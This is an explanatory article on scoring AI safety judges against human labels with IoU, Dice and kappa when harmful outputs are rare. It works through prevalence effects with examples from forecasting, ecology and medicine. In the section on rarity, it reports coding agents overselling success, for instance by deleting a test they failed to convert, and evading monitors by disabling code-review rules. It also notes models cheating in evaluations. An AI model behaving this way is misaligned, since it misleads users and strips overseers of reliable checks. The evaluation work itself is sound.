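# Using Jaccard overlap (IoU) to check AI judges against human labels when harmful outputs are rare

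## What is compared: two sets of labels and a rare behaviour

People who evaluate AI systems for safety often need to know how frequently a model does something harmful, such as misreporting its own work, cheating on a task or helping a user build a weapon. There are usually far more outputs than anyone has time to read, so evaluators use a judge, which is a language model or smaller classifier. The judge receives each output with a written description of the behaviour and labels the output as harmful or harmless. People label some of the same outputs by hand. Evaluators then look at how well the two sets of labels match to decide whether they can rely on the judge for the outputs no person has read.

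The Jaccard index, or intersection over union (IoU), is one way to score how well the judge's labels match the human labels. It is the number of outputs that both the judge and the people flagged as harmful, divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. A score of 1 means they flagged exactly the same outputs, and a score of 0 means they had no flags in common. The index ignores outputs that both labelled harmless. This is appealing when harm is rare, because those outputs are then nearly the whole sample, and a statistic that gives credit for them will be high for almost any judge. Ignoring them also has drawbacks, some of which a small example can show.

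### Four counts and the statistics built on them

Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find the harmful behaviour in ten. The judge flags fifteen of the same 1,000 outputs, including eight of those ten.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: harmful** | 8 true positives (TP) | 7 false positives (FP) | 15 |
| **Judge: harmless** | 2 false negatives (FN) | 983 true negatives (TN) | 985 |
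| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The cells are named on the assumption that the human labels are correct. People mislabel outputs too, sometimes often enough to matter, but the standard definitions and the example don't account for this. All the usual statistics are calculated from these four counts.

| Statistic | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all outputs | 1.0% |
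| Raw agreement | (TP + TN) / all outputs | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 7/990 = 0.007 |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 983/990 = 0.993 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 8/17 = 0.47 |
| Dice, or F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.64 |

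So the same judge, on the same outputs, scores anywhere from 0.47 to 0.99 depending on the measure. Raw agreement is the least useful of these measures, because a judge that never flagged anything would have an IoU of 0 but still agree with the human labels on all 990 harmless outputs. Its raw agreement would be 99.0%, compared with 99.1% for the judge in the example.

The judge's false positive rate is only 0.7%, but its precision is just over 50%, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. It wrongly flags about seven of the 990 harmless outputs, almost as many as the eight harmful ones it caught, so nearly half of its flags are wrong. A reader who sees a specificity of 99.3% therefore also needs to work out the number of false flags before taking it as reassuring.

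Cohen's kappa measures how much better the two sides agree than they would if each flagged outputs independently at its own rate. The judge flags 1.5% of outputs and the people 1.0%, so by chance both would flag 0.015 × 0.010 = 0.00015 of the outputs and both would pass 0.985 × 0.990 = 0.97515 of them. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9753. Observed agreement is 0.991, so kappa is 0.0157 / 0.0247, or about 0.64. This is almost the same as Dice because positives are so rare. Kappa is also known for giving paradoxical values when one label dominates, so it may not solve the problem with raw agreement.

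IoU counts a missed harm and a false alarm each as one disagreement. Suppose two other judges label the same 1,000 outputs. One catches all ten harmful outputs and raises eleven false alarms, for an IoU of 10/21, or 0.48. The other catches only five and raises no false alarms, for an IoU of 5/10, or 0.50. The second judge scores slightly higher even though it misses half the harmful outputs. An evaluator who plans to have people read every flagged output would surely prefer the first judge, since the readers can quickly discard eleven false alarms but will never see the five harmful outputs that the second judge missed.

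### IoU and Dice are the same measurement on two scales

Write E for the errors, FP + FN. Then Dice is 2TP / (2TP + E), and 2 minus Dice is (2TP + 2E) / (2TP + E). Dividing the one by the other leaves TP / (TP + E), which is IoU. Hence

IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice), and in the other direction Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

In the example, 0.64 / 1.36 is 0.47. Anyone who has one of the two scores can calculate the other without knowing the number of true negatives or the sample size.

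A team that picks its judge by IoU on a given sample will pick the same one as a team that uses F1. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012), a review of the statistics that researchers use to pick the best of several classifiers, points out that two measures related in this way always put classifiers in the same order on the same data. The review mistakenly calls the relation linear. The formula describes a curve, but the order stays the same because the curve always rises.

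IoU and Dice differ enough to mislead a reader who mixes them up. IoU is lower than Dice everywhere except at 0 and 1, by as much as 0.17, and the gap for the judge in the example is close to that maximum. An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice of 0.67, though it may sound like chance agreement. A threshold such as "accept the judge above 0.7" is much stricter when applied to IoU than to Dice.

Dice and IoU rank judges in the same order on a single validation set, but they can disagree when scores are averaged over several sets. Suppose one judge has Dice scores of 0.90 and 0.50 on two validation sets and a second judge has 0.71 on both. The second judge has the higher mean Dice, 0.71 to 0.70. Converted to IoU, the first judge's scores are 0.82 and 0.33, for a mean of 0.58, while the second judge's mean is 0.55. The order reverses because the conversion stretches the upper end of the scale,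 so uneven scores give a higher mean IoU than even scores with the same mean Dice.

The identity matters mostly because much more has been written about F1 than about IoU. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, complained that it had become virtually impossible to publish in information retrieval or language processing without reporting F1. He identifies F1 with the Dice coefficient and with positive specific agreement, a statistic for comparing two human raters. Findings and objections published under any of these names also apply to IoU.

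One of Powers's objections to F1 is that a system can score high by guessing. The English word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and language systems that labelled it a noun in every case got 100% recall and 90% precision, for an F1 of about 0.95. Guessing works there because the label being scored is common. When harm is rare, a judge that flagged all 1,000 outputs in the example would have an IoU of only 0.01. Guessing therefore inflates IoU less for rare labels than for common ones, and far less than it inflates raw agreement.

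Positive specific agreement assumes two raters of equal standing, which justifies dividing by their average number of flags. Powers thinks this is hardly appropriate when one set of labels comes from people and the other from the system under test, and this objection is harder to dismiss than the others. IoU also treats the two sets of labels alike, so swapping the judge and the people leaves the score unchanged. If the human labels are correct, this loses information, since sensitivity and precision would show which way the judge errs. Treating both sets alike is easier to defend if the human labels are themselves doubtful.

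The complaint that F1 ignores true negatives matters less when the goal is to find rare harm. Powers himself allows that the measure is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class, which nearly describes this case. But a score that leaves out true negatives can still change with prevalence, because more harmless outputs give the judge more chances to raise false alarms.

### How rare the behaviours are

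A prevalence of 1% is realistic for some of the behaviours that evaluators now look for. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software for a user. Some sessions came from a public collection, SWE-chat, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang looked for two behaviours. "Overselling success" covers misleading or false statements about the work. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it failed to convert. "Monitor evasion" covers weakening a check on the work without the user's permission, for instance by switching off the rule that someone must review code before it joins the main version.

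The judge, Claude Opus 5 with a long written rubric, could mark a case as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences. It found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 and 0.1% of 3,627. The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour describes only the public SWE-chat sessions, and the rate across both sources is nearer 1%. That is roughly 90 sessions for each behaviour. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules for an agent to break. A validation set drawn from such data could contain very few independent severe cases.

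These percentages are the shares of outputs flagged, which can differ from the prevalence. The judge in the example flags 1.5% of outputs when the true prevalence is 1.0%.

How far to trust the Transluce figures depends on how the team checked the judge, and they mostly checked the cases it had flagged. Zhang had a language model expand a plain description of each behaviour into a rubric, then rewrote the rubric by hand where needed. The team ran the judge on 100 randomly sampled sessions, read cases it had flagged as severe, and revised the rubric's wording. They also compared the judge's labels with a small hand-labelled set. After several rounds, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe flag and decide whether to overturn it, and people reviewed the disagreements.

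Reading flagged cases is a good way to find false positives, which Zhang particularly wanted to avoid, but it cannot reveal severe cases that the judge missed. The 100 random sessions do not help much either, because at a prevalence of 2% a sample of that size contains two severe cases on average, and about 13% of such samples contain none. Zhang gives no score for the comparison with the hand-labelled set, so readers cannot fill in the false-negative cell.

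The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language-model monitor to measure how often AI models cheated in its evaluations. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. They still treat the measured rates as lower bounds.

Rarity depends on the model as well as the behaviour. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, each averaged over 25 scenarios. The same judge may therefore have to label one set of runs in which 1 in 125 is positive and another in which nearly 1 in 5 is.

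### What evaluators report in practice

Safety papers of 2025 and 2026 mostly report a judge's match with people as raw agreement, kappa or F1 rather than IoU. A fairly typical example is *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or encourage dependence. Six people labelled 90 responses, two to each response, and the team compared their labels with those of the judge, Claude Opus 4.6. Judge and people agreed in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with one another in 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Agreement between people is a sensible benchmark for the judge, but violations are common in this test, with models' rates running from about 14% to more than 60%. The team had searched 3.2 million prompts for ones that provoke violations, so its figures are little guide to how the judge would do on ordinary traffic.

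A reader also can't calculate the IoU from 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71. If the judge and people flag equally often, those figures fit a sample in which about 36% of responses are violations, where the IoU is 0.69, but also one with about 64% violations, where it is 0.81. Kappa stays the same if the two labels are swapped, whereas IoU changes because it leaves out the responses that neither the judge nor people flagged. Readers can calculate the IoU directly when a paper reports how many responses were flagged by both, by the judge only, by people only and by neither.

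Jaccard scores appear mainly where each item carries a set of labels, or where annotators mark passages of text. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models for moral judgments on 500 short items. They reported raw agreement and kappa for the verdicts, and used Jaccard overlap only where a rater could choose several moral principles to justify a verdict, such as harm, justice or respect. The overlap between people and models was 0.350 on everyday moral questions and 0.235 on questions about duties and excuses; between one person and another it was 0.420 and 0.265. These numbers measure the overlap between two lists of reasons for the same item, so they should not be compared with the 0.47 in the example, which measures the overlap between two sets of flagged outputs. It is unclear how often evaluators use IoU to compare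 yes-or-no verdicts on a rare harm. Most published validations will at best offer an F1 score, which the reader can convert to IoU.

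## How IoU changes as the behaviour becomes rarer

As harmful outputs become rarer, IoU falls even if the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rate, because its false alarms come to outnumber the real cases.

### The same judge at four levels of prevalence

Take N outputs with prevalence p, and a judge with sensitivity s and false positive rate f. There are pN harmful outputs, and the judge catches psN of them. It also wrongly flags (1 − p)fN harmless ones. The people flag every harmful output, so the outputs with at least one flag are the pN harmful ones plus the false alarms. Dividing the shared flags by that total, N cancels, which leaves

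IoU = p·s / (p + (1 − p)·f).

The table applies this to a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, with 10,000 outputs in each row.

| Prevalence | Harmful outputs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
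| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The judge misses one harmful output in ten in every row, so the fall in IoU comes entirely from false alarms. At 50% prevalence there is one harmless output for each harmful one, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm for every twenty harmful outputs. At 0.1% there are 999 harmless outputs for each harmful one, and the same rate produces about fifty false alarms per harmful output. In the bottom two rows, false alarms make up nearly all the disagreement, so IoU nearly equals precision.

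Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p gives IoU = s / (1 + f(1 − p)/p), where f(1 − p)/p is the number of false alarms per harmful output. When harm is common, that number is small and IoU is close to its maximum, s. When prevalence is about equal to the judge's false positive rate (about 5% for the judge in the table), there is roughly one false alarm per harmful output and IoU is about half of s. At much lower prevalence, IoU is roughly s·p/f, so it shrinks almost in proportion to prevalence.

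A high IoU on a rare harm therefore requires a very low false positive rate. When prevalence is 1%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 must wrongly flag no more than 0.8% of harmless outputs to reach an IoU of 0.5. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the limit is 0.08%, or one harmless output in 1,250.

Gray Swan's tracker shows cheating in 0.8% of one model's runs and 18.6% of another's, so this effect could be large even within a single project. If those rates were the true prevalences, the judge in the table would have an IoU of 0.125 on the first model's runs and 0.74 on the second's. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the judge was far more accurate on the second model's runs.

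Comparing IoU scores from different validation sets can also rank judges in the wrong order. Suppose a second judge has the same sensitivity of 0.90 but wrongly flags only 1% of harmless outputs, which makes it the better judge. On a set with 1% prevalence, its IoU is 0.45, lower than the first judge's 0.62 on a set with 10% prevalence.

Testing both judges on the same outputs removes that unfairness, but which judge scores higher can still depend on how common harm is in those outputs. At 50% prevalence, a cautious judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.5% has an IoU of 0.60, compared with 0.86 for the judge in the table. At 1% prevalence, the cautious judge scores higher, with an IoU of 0.40 compared with 0.15.

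### The score that guessing earns

Prevalence also affects the IoU that a judge can get by luck. A judge that flags outputs at random at rate q catches a share q of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share q of the harmless ones. Setting s and f both equal to q in the formula gives

chance-level IoU = pq / (p + q − pq).

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that this is the expected score of any two raters who flag independently at rates p and q. They look only at the items that at least one rater flagged. Each of those has the same probability of carrying both flags, pq divided by p + q − pq, so that is also the expected share that carries both. (If neither rater flags anything the index is undefined, and they assign it this value.)

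Two raters who each flag half of all outputs at random have an expected IoU of 1/3. If each flags 1%, the expected IoU falls to about 0.005. A judge that guesses can raise its expected IoU by flagging more outputs, but the most it can expect is the prevalence p, which it reaches by flagging everything.

Chance-level scores and false alarms both lower IoU when harm is rare, and the two effects are easy to confuse. To separate them, the next table compares the IoU of the judge with sensitivity 0.90 and false positive rate 0.05 with the expected IoU of a guesser that flags equally often.

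| Prevalence | Share flagged | Judge's IoU | Guesser's IoU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.62 | 0.061 | 10 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.15 | 0.0086 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.018 | 0.0010 | 18 |

The judge's score falls with each row, but the ratio of its score to the guesser's grows. An IoU of 0.32 would be worthless in the first row and excellent in the third. The table also suggests that subtracting the chance-level score, as kappa-like statistics do, can't bring the judge's score back up to 0.86, because the chance-level score in the lower rows is already close to zero.

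Ecologists have made the mistake of using a single chance level for every prevalence. They use the Jaccard index to test whether two species tend to live in the same places, so sites correspond to outputs and the two species to the two raters. In *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets*, Mainali, Bewick and colleagues (2017) point out that the standard significance test for the index assumes each species is present at half of all sites, and so compares every score with 0.33. Two common species can then appear associated just because both are nearly everywhere, and two unrelated rare species can appear to avoid each other. In their data on skin bacteria, 74% of species pairs included at least one species found in fewer than a tenth of samples. An evaluator who compared the judge's 0.15 with 0.33 would make the same mistake and conclude that the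 judge agrees with people less than expected by chance.

*A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) argues that raw Jaccard scores are uninterpretable because they depend on prevalence. It shows that an index of 0.6 can mean a strong positive or a strong negative association between two species, depending on how common the species are.

The same IoU can reflect close agreement when flags are rare and the least possible overlap when they are common. Suppose two raters each flag 8 of 100 outputs, with 6 flagged by both. They flagged 10 outputs between them, so the IoU is 0.6. Raters flagging at random would agree this well less than once in a million tries. Now suppose two raters each flag 80 of 100 outputs, with 60 flagged by both. They flagged all 100 between them, so the IoU is again 0.6. This is the lowest score possible for raters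 who each flag 80 outputs, because they must have at least 60 in common. Each rater passed 20 outputs, and the two sets of 20 had none in common, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Those probabilities come from the null model that Mainali and colleagues use. It takes the number of sites N as fixed, along with the numbers of sites that hold each species, m₁ and m₂. It treats every site as equally likely to be occupied, has the two species settle independently, and assumes that observers record them without error. The probability that exactly k sites hold both species is then hypergeometric, the distribution that describes drawing from a pack of cards without putting any back:

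P(k) = C(m₁, k) × C(N − m₁, m₂ − k) / C(N, m₂),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a judge, this amounts to leaving the people's flags where they are and dealing the judge's flags out at random. In the earlier example, where people flagged ten outputs in 1,000 and the judge flagged fifteen, random dealing gives an average overlap of 0.15 outputs and an IoU of about 0.006. The judge's actual overlap was eight outputs and its IoU 0.47, so luck is not a serious explanation. The assumption of error-free records is the one that carries over worst to harmfulness labels.

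Mainali and colleagues reanalysed three published studies, and in one of them the main finding reversed. That study used 10,892 plant records, covering 1,831 species on 16 islands of the Tuscan Archipelago, to compare the species recorded on each island in 1830–1950 with those recorded in 1951–2015. In theory, isolated islands should have less stable plant communities than well-connected ones. Stability rose with isolation when measured with the Jaccard index, but fell, as predicted, when Mainali and colleagues replaced the index with a log odds ratio, which does not shift with prevalence under their null model. They attribute the difference to chance overlap, which is greater between lists that contain more of the species.

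The reversal shows that the choice of index can change a study's conclusion. It is weaker evidence that the new conclusion is right, because that conclusion is favoured partly for fitting the theory better. Prevalence varied a great deal between islands, but in another reanalysis, of mutations that protect bacteria against 12 antibiotics, it was low throughout and varied little, and the two measures rose and fell together, though loosely. A set of rare harms is more like the antibiotic case. Comparing IoU scores across behaviours that are about equally rare is much less risky than comparing a rare behaviour with a common one.

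### Forecasters and doctors found the same dependence

Meteorologists have used IoU since the 1880s, and they call it the threat score or critical success index. An early example is the set of tornado forecasts that John Finley published in 1884. *Finley Tornados*, a page by the Australian research centre CAWCR, lists 28 tornadoes correctly forecast, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but his threat score was only 28/123, or 0.23. He caught 55% of the tornadoes and gave false warnings on 2.6% of the occasions without one. If tornadoes had struck on 10% of occasions instead of 1.8%, the same two rates would have given a threat score of 0.44.

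The US National Weather Service later used a form of this index to rate its warnings, so a forecaster's rating depended partly on the local climate. Schaefer (1990), in *The Critical Success Index as an Indicator of Warning Skill*, showed that the index is proportional to how often the event occurs, and that forecasters in places with few severe storms therefore scored worse than their skill deserved. By the formula above, the index is roughly proportional to the event's frequency only when the event is much rarer than the false positive rate. But if hit rates and false positive rates are the same everywhere, forecasters in places with fewer storms score lower however common storms are overall. Schaefer proposed a version of the index corrected for chance.

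Mbizvo and Larner (2024) found the same result in medicine. *On the Dependence of the Critical Success Index (CSI) on Prevalence* uses data from 755 patients who took a short memory and thinking test at a clinic in Liverpool. The test caught 91.2% of the dementia cases and correctly cleared 70.7% of the other patients. With those two rates fixed, the index is 0.25 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.71 at 50% and 0.88 at 90%. Mbizvo and Larner believed they were the first to study the question in detail, 34 years after Schaefer. Results may spread poorly between fields when each has its own name for the index. They also tried two other calculations that hold the share of patients who test positive fixed as prevalence changes. With a fixed test, that share would change too, and one of the calculations gives scores above 1, the index's maximum.

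All these calculations hold sensitivity and the false positive rate constant, but both can change in real forecasts. In *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*, Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004) examined 6,226 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, and made the event rarer by raising the amount of rain that counted as one. The threat score fell towards zero because the heaviest rain was harder to predict, which lowered the hit rate. The false positive rate also fell, roughly in line with the frequency of the event, so a surge in false alarms was not the cause. Safety evaluators do something similar when they count only severe cases of a behaviour, as Zhang did with coding agents. A stricter definition makes positives rarer, and may also change how hard they are to recognise.

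### When IoU does not change

Baldwin and Kain (2006), in *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency*, concluded, contrary to Schaefer, that the threat score does not depend on event frequency. They used imaginary forecasts on a square map, with one circle marking where rain fell and another marking where it was forecast. When the circles are the same size and their centres are one radius apart, the forecast covers 39% of the rainy area. The overlap is 24% of the area the two circles cover together, so the threat score is 0.24. Baldwin and Kain then enlarged the circles and the distance between them in proportion, until rain covered 28% of the map instead of 3%. The threat score stayed at 0.24 because the circles still overlapped by the same proportion.

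Keeping the relative size and position of the forecast and rain circles fixed forces the false positive rate to change with the area of rain. False alarms are the part of the forecast circle outside the rain circle, so their area grows and shrinks with the rain. The false positive rate is about 2% when rain covers 3% of the map and 24% when it covers 28%.

Baldwin and Kain saw that this explained the disagreement. Mason's 1989 analysis had fixed the hit rate and the false positive rate, and had found the threat score highly sensitive to frequency. They redrew their circles to meet Mason's condition, with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The threat score then rose from 0.37 to 0.57 as the rainy area went from 10% of the map to 30%, as the formula predicts. To keep both rates fixed, though, they had to shrink the forecast circle relative to the rainy area, from 1.6 times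 its size to slightly less than its size. They concluded that any claim about a score's sensitivity to frequency depends on what the analyst holds constant.

The general condition follows from writing IoU in terms of precision and recall. One divided by IoU is (TP + FP + FN)/TP, or 1 + FP/TP + FN/TP. One divided by precision is 1 + FP/TP, and one divided by recall is 1 + FN/TP. So

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

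IoU depends only on precision and recall, so if both stay the same as harm becomes rarer, IoU does too. With recall fixed, precision stays the same only if false alarms fall in proportion to the harm. For the judge in the tables to keep its IoU of 0.62 when prevalence drops from 10% to 1%, its false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.45%, and at a prevalence of 0.1% it would have to be 0.045%.

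The strongest recommendation of Jaccard-type scores for rare positives implicitly assumes this condition. *Without quality presence–absence data, discrimination metrics such as TSS can be misleading* (Leroy, Delsol and colleagues, 2018) examines models that predict where a species lives. Ecologists often score these models by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, called the true skill statistic in ecology and Youden's J in other fields. In one example, a species occupies 1% of the study area. The model finds every occupied site, but the species is absent from 75% of the range it predicts. The model's true skill statistic is 0.97, while its Dice score is 0.40, which corresponds to an IoU of 0.25. The lower scores are surely a better warning to anyone who has to act on the predictions.

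Leroy and colleagues then simulated three kinds of model on species that occupied between 1% and 60% of the area. One model overpredicted where the species occurred, one underpredicted, and one did both. Dice stayed level at every prevalence, while the true skill statistic rose for rarer species whenever the model overpredicted. They took this to show that prevalence biases the true skill statistic but not Dice or Jaccard.

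But they defined overprediction as the share of predicted sites that are wrong, which is one minus precision, and underprediction as the share of occupied sites that the model misses, which is one minus recall. Dice could not change because the simulation kept these rates at 40% or zero throughout. If they had fixed sensitivity and the false positive rate instead, the true skill statistic would have stayed level and Dice would have fallen. The simulation correctly illustrates the identity above, but it doesn't show which index is independent of prevalence. Leroy and colleagues recommend the Jaccard family only where the share of positives in the sample matches the true share, and found that none of the scores they tested was reliable otherwise. This matters for anyone who validates a judge on an enriched sample.

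A measure is usually considered independent of prevalence if its value stays constant whenever the model is equally good. Somodi, Lepesi and Botta-Dukát (2017), in *Prevalence dependence in model goodness measures*, point out that applying this definition requires first deciding what makes two models equally good when the data differ. Schaefer required equal hit and false positive rates, while Leroy required equal precision and recall. IoU changes with prevalence under Schaefer's criterion but stays constant under Leroy's, so whether it depends on prevalence is determined by how the judge's errors behave as the behaviour becomes rarer.

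### Which assumption fits a safety judge

When harmless outputs are added to a sample, the effect on a safety judge's IoU depends on how easily the judge mistakes them for harm. In the earlier set of 1,000 outputs, the judge caught eight of ten harmful ones and raised seven false alarms, for an IoU of 0.47. Adding 9,000 harmless outputs lowers prevalence from 1% to 0.1%. If the new outputs are recipes and weather questions that no judge would flag, only the true negatives increase, and IoU stays at 0.47. If they are as easy to mistake for harm as the original harmless outputs, the judge raises about 71 false alarms in total, and IoU falls to 0.10.

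Precision is more likely to stay stable as the behaviour becomes rarer if the judge's false positives are near misses. For example, a judge that looks for agents overselling their work will tend to wrongly flag sessions where the agent was vague or a little too cheerful about a half-finished task. If developers train a model to report its work more honestly, those borderline sessions may become rarer along with the real cases. Other false positives have little to do with the harm. A judge for weapons-related help may wrongly flag chemistry homework, and a model that gets better at refusing dangerous requests will still help with homework just as often. The false positive rate then stays the same, and IoU drops.

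Some direct evidence comes from language-model labels, although it compares different labels rather than one label at different prevalences. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 label each Polish text three times for 24 qualities, mostly emotions. They measured agreement using positive specific agreement, which is the same as Dice. The runs agreed better on labels that applied more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between frequency and agreement across the 24 labels. The correlation was 0.63 when they compared the model with one human annotator, and they found no significant correlation when they compared it with a second. All three results also hold for IoU, because it ranks labels in the same order as Dice.

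If precision and recall had been unrelated to frequency, IoU between runs would not have correlated with frequency, so the correlation counts against assuming that IoU is stable. It doesn't show that error rates were constant, because the rarer qualities may also have been vaguer. The human comparisons are even weaker evidence because the two annotators checked only 200 texts, so a label that applied to 5% of them had about ten positives. For most of the texts, the annotators also corrected labels that the model had already filled in, which probably raised agreement.

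When a judge will be used on rarer harm than it was tested on, assuming constant error rates seems safer than assuming a stable IoU. If false positives in fact become rarer along with the harm, the evaluator will have prepared for too many of them. Wrongly assuming a stable IoU is worse, because most of the outputs the judge flags as harmful could then be false positives. But an evaluator needn't rely on either assumption for long, because the false positive rate is fairly easy to check.

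The first check requires no human labels. False alarms are a subset of flags, so the share of outputs a judge flags wrongly cannot exceed the share it flags. If a judge had a false positive rate of 5% on its validation set but flags only 1.4% of ordinary traffic, its false positive rate on that traffic must be below 5%. The same reasoning applies to Transluce's figures. After review, its procedure found severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 of the organisation's own sessions, to one decimal place, so it can have wrongly flagged at most one or two of them. The false positive rate could have been higher on the public sessions, where the same procedure flagged 1.9%.

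A flag rate above the old false positive rate is harder to interpret, because the extra flags could be correct. People then have to read a random sample of flagged outputs from groups where the harm is more or less common, such as different models or task types. From these samples, they can estimate the number of false alarms per harmless output in each group. If that number is about the same in every group, the evaluator can put it into the formula with the prevalence of the new traffic. If it falls in proportion to the harm's prevalence, the IoU from the validation set also applies to the new traffic. If the result is somewhere in between, the evaluator needs a new estimate of the false positive rate on the traffic where the judge will be used.

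Checking whether sensitivity has stayed the same takes much more labour, because missed harms are scattered among the outputs that nobody flagged. Sensitivity may well change. Mbizvo and Larner note that a medical test's sensitivity varies with the mix of patients, and the rainfall forecasts missed more of the rarest events. A model that seldom misbehaves might do so more subtly than one that misbehaves often, and a judge that catches 90% of the cruder cases could miss many of the subtle ones.

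## Whether correcting for chance helps: kappa, PABAK and AC1

One reason to correct for chance is to make scores comparable between common and rare harms. Cohen's kappa includes this correction, but it is known for being low even when raters agree on nearly everything. Safety papers from 2026 often cite this "kappa paradox" to explain away a low kappa or to justify replacing it with PABAK or AC1, which stay high when one label dominates. This is usually a mistake for rare harms. Kappa is then almost equal to Dice, so a low value means that the judge and the people seldom flagged the same outputs. PABAK and AC1 can be close to 1 even if the judge flags nothing.

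### High agreement, low kappa

Suppose three pairs of raters each label 1,000 outputs. In each pair, each rater marks ten outputs as harmful that the other does not, so the pair disagrees on 20 outputs and has a raw agreement of 98%.

| Both flagged | Only one flagged | Neither flagged | Chance agreement | Kappa | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 20 | 490 | 0.500 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
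| 10 | 20 | 970 | 0.961 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 20 | 980 | 0.980 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement the raters achieve. In the top row, the raters would agree on half the outputs by chance, so they had 50 percentage points to gain and gained 48. In the middle row, each rater flags only 2% of outputs, so they would agree on 96.1% by chance. That leaves 3.9 points to gain, and the 20 disagreements remove two of those points, so kappa drops to about a half. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990 as high agreement but low kappa.

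The drop in kappa is surprising only when compared with the raw agreement. At least one rater in the middle row flagged 30 of the outputs, but both flagged only ten of them, and the raters in the bottom row had no flagged outputs in common. IoU falls along with kappa, so it is subject to the same paradox. In such cases it is high only when the evaluator scores the common label. If the middle pair's labels were scored for harmlessness instead of harm, their IoU would be 970/990, or 0.98.

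Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which kappa is higher for raters who use a label at different rates. Kilem Gwet, the statistician who devised AC1, gives an example in *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2002). Two pairs of raters each agree on 60 of 100 cases. In the first pair, one rater says yes to 60 cases and the other to 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second pair, the raters say yes to 60 and 30 cases, and kappa is 0.26, because these rates lower chance agreement from 54% to 46%.

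This second effect almost disappears when positives are rare. Suppose an AI judge and a human label 1,000 outputs, flag the same eight, and disagree on ten others. Kappa is 0.610 if each flagged five of those ten, and 0.611 if one of them flagged all ten.

### For rare harms, kappa is nearly Dice

In terms of the four counts,

kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)].

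Dividing top and bottom by TN gives

kappa = 2(TP − FP × FN / TN) / [(TP + FP)(1 + FP / TN) + (TP + FN)(1 + FN / TN)].

As the number of harmless outputs grows, every fraction with TN in its denominator shrinks towards zero, and kappa approaches 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is the Dice coefficient.

Kappa approaches Dice as the number of shared negatives grows. Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed this out in 2005 for problems such as comparing two internet searches, where nobody can count the documents that neither search found. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates it with a table of 227 shared positives, 81 disagreements and 192 shared negatives, which gives a kappa of 0.675 and a Dice of 0.849. Raising the number of shared negatives to 39,992 and leaving the other counts alone brings kappa to 0.848. Weather forecasters already knew this. Stephenson and colleagues credit the result to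 Doswell and colleagues in 1990, who called kappa the "Heidke skill score".

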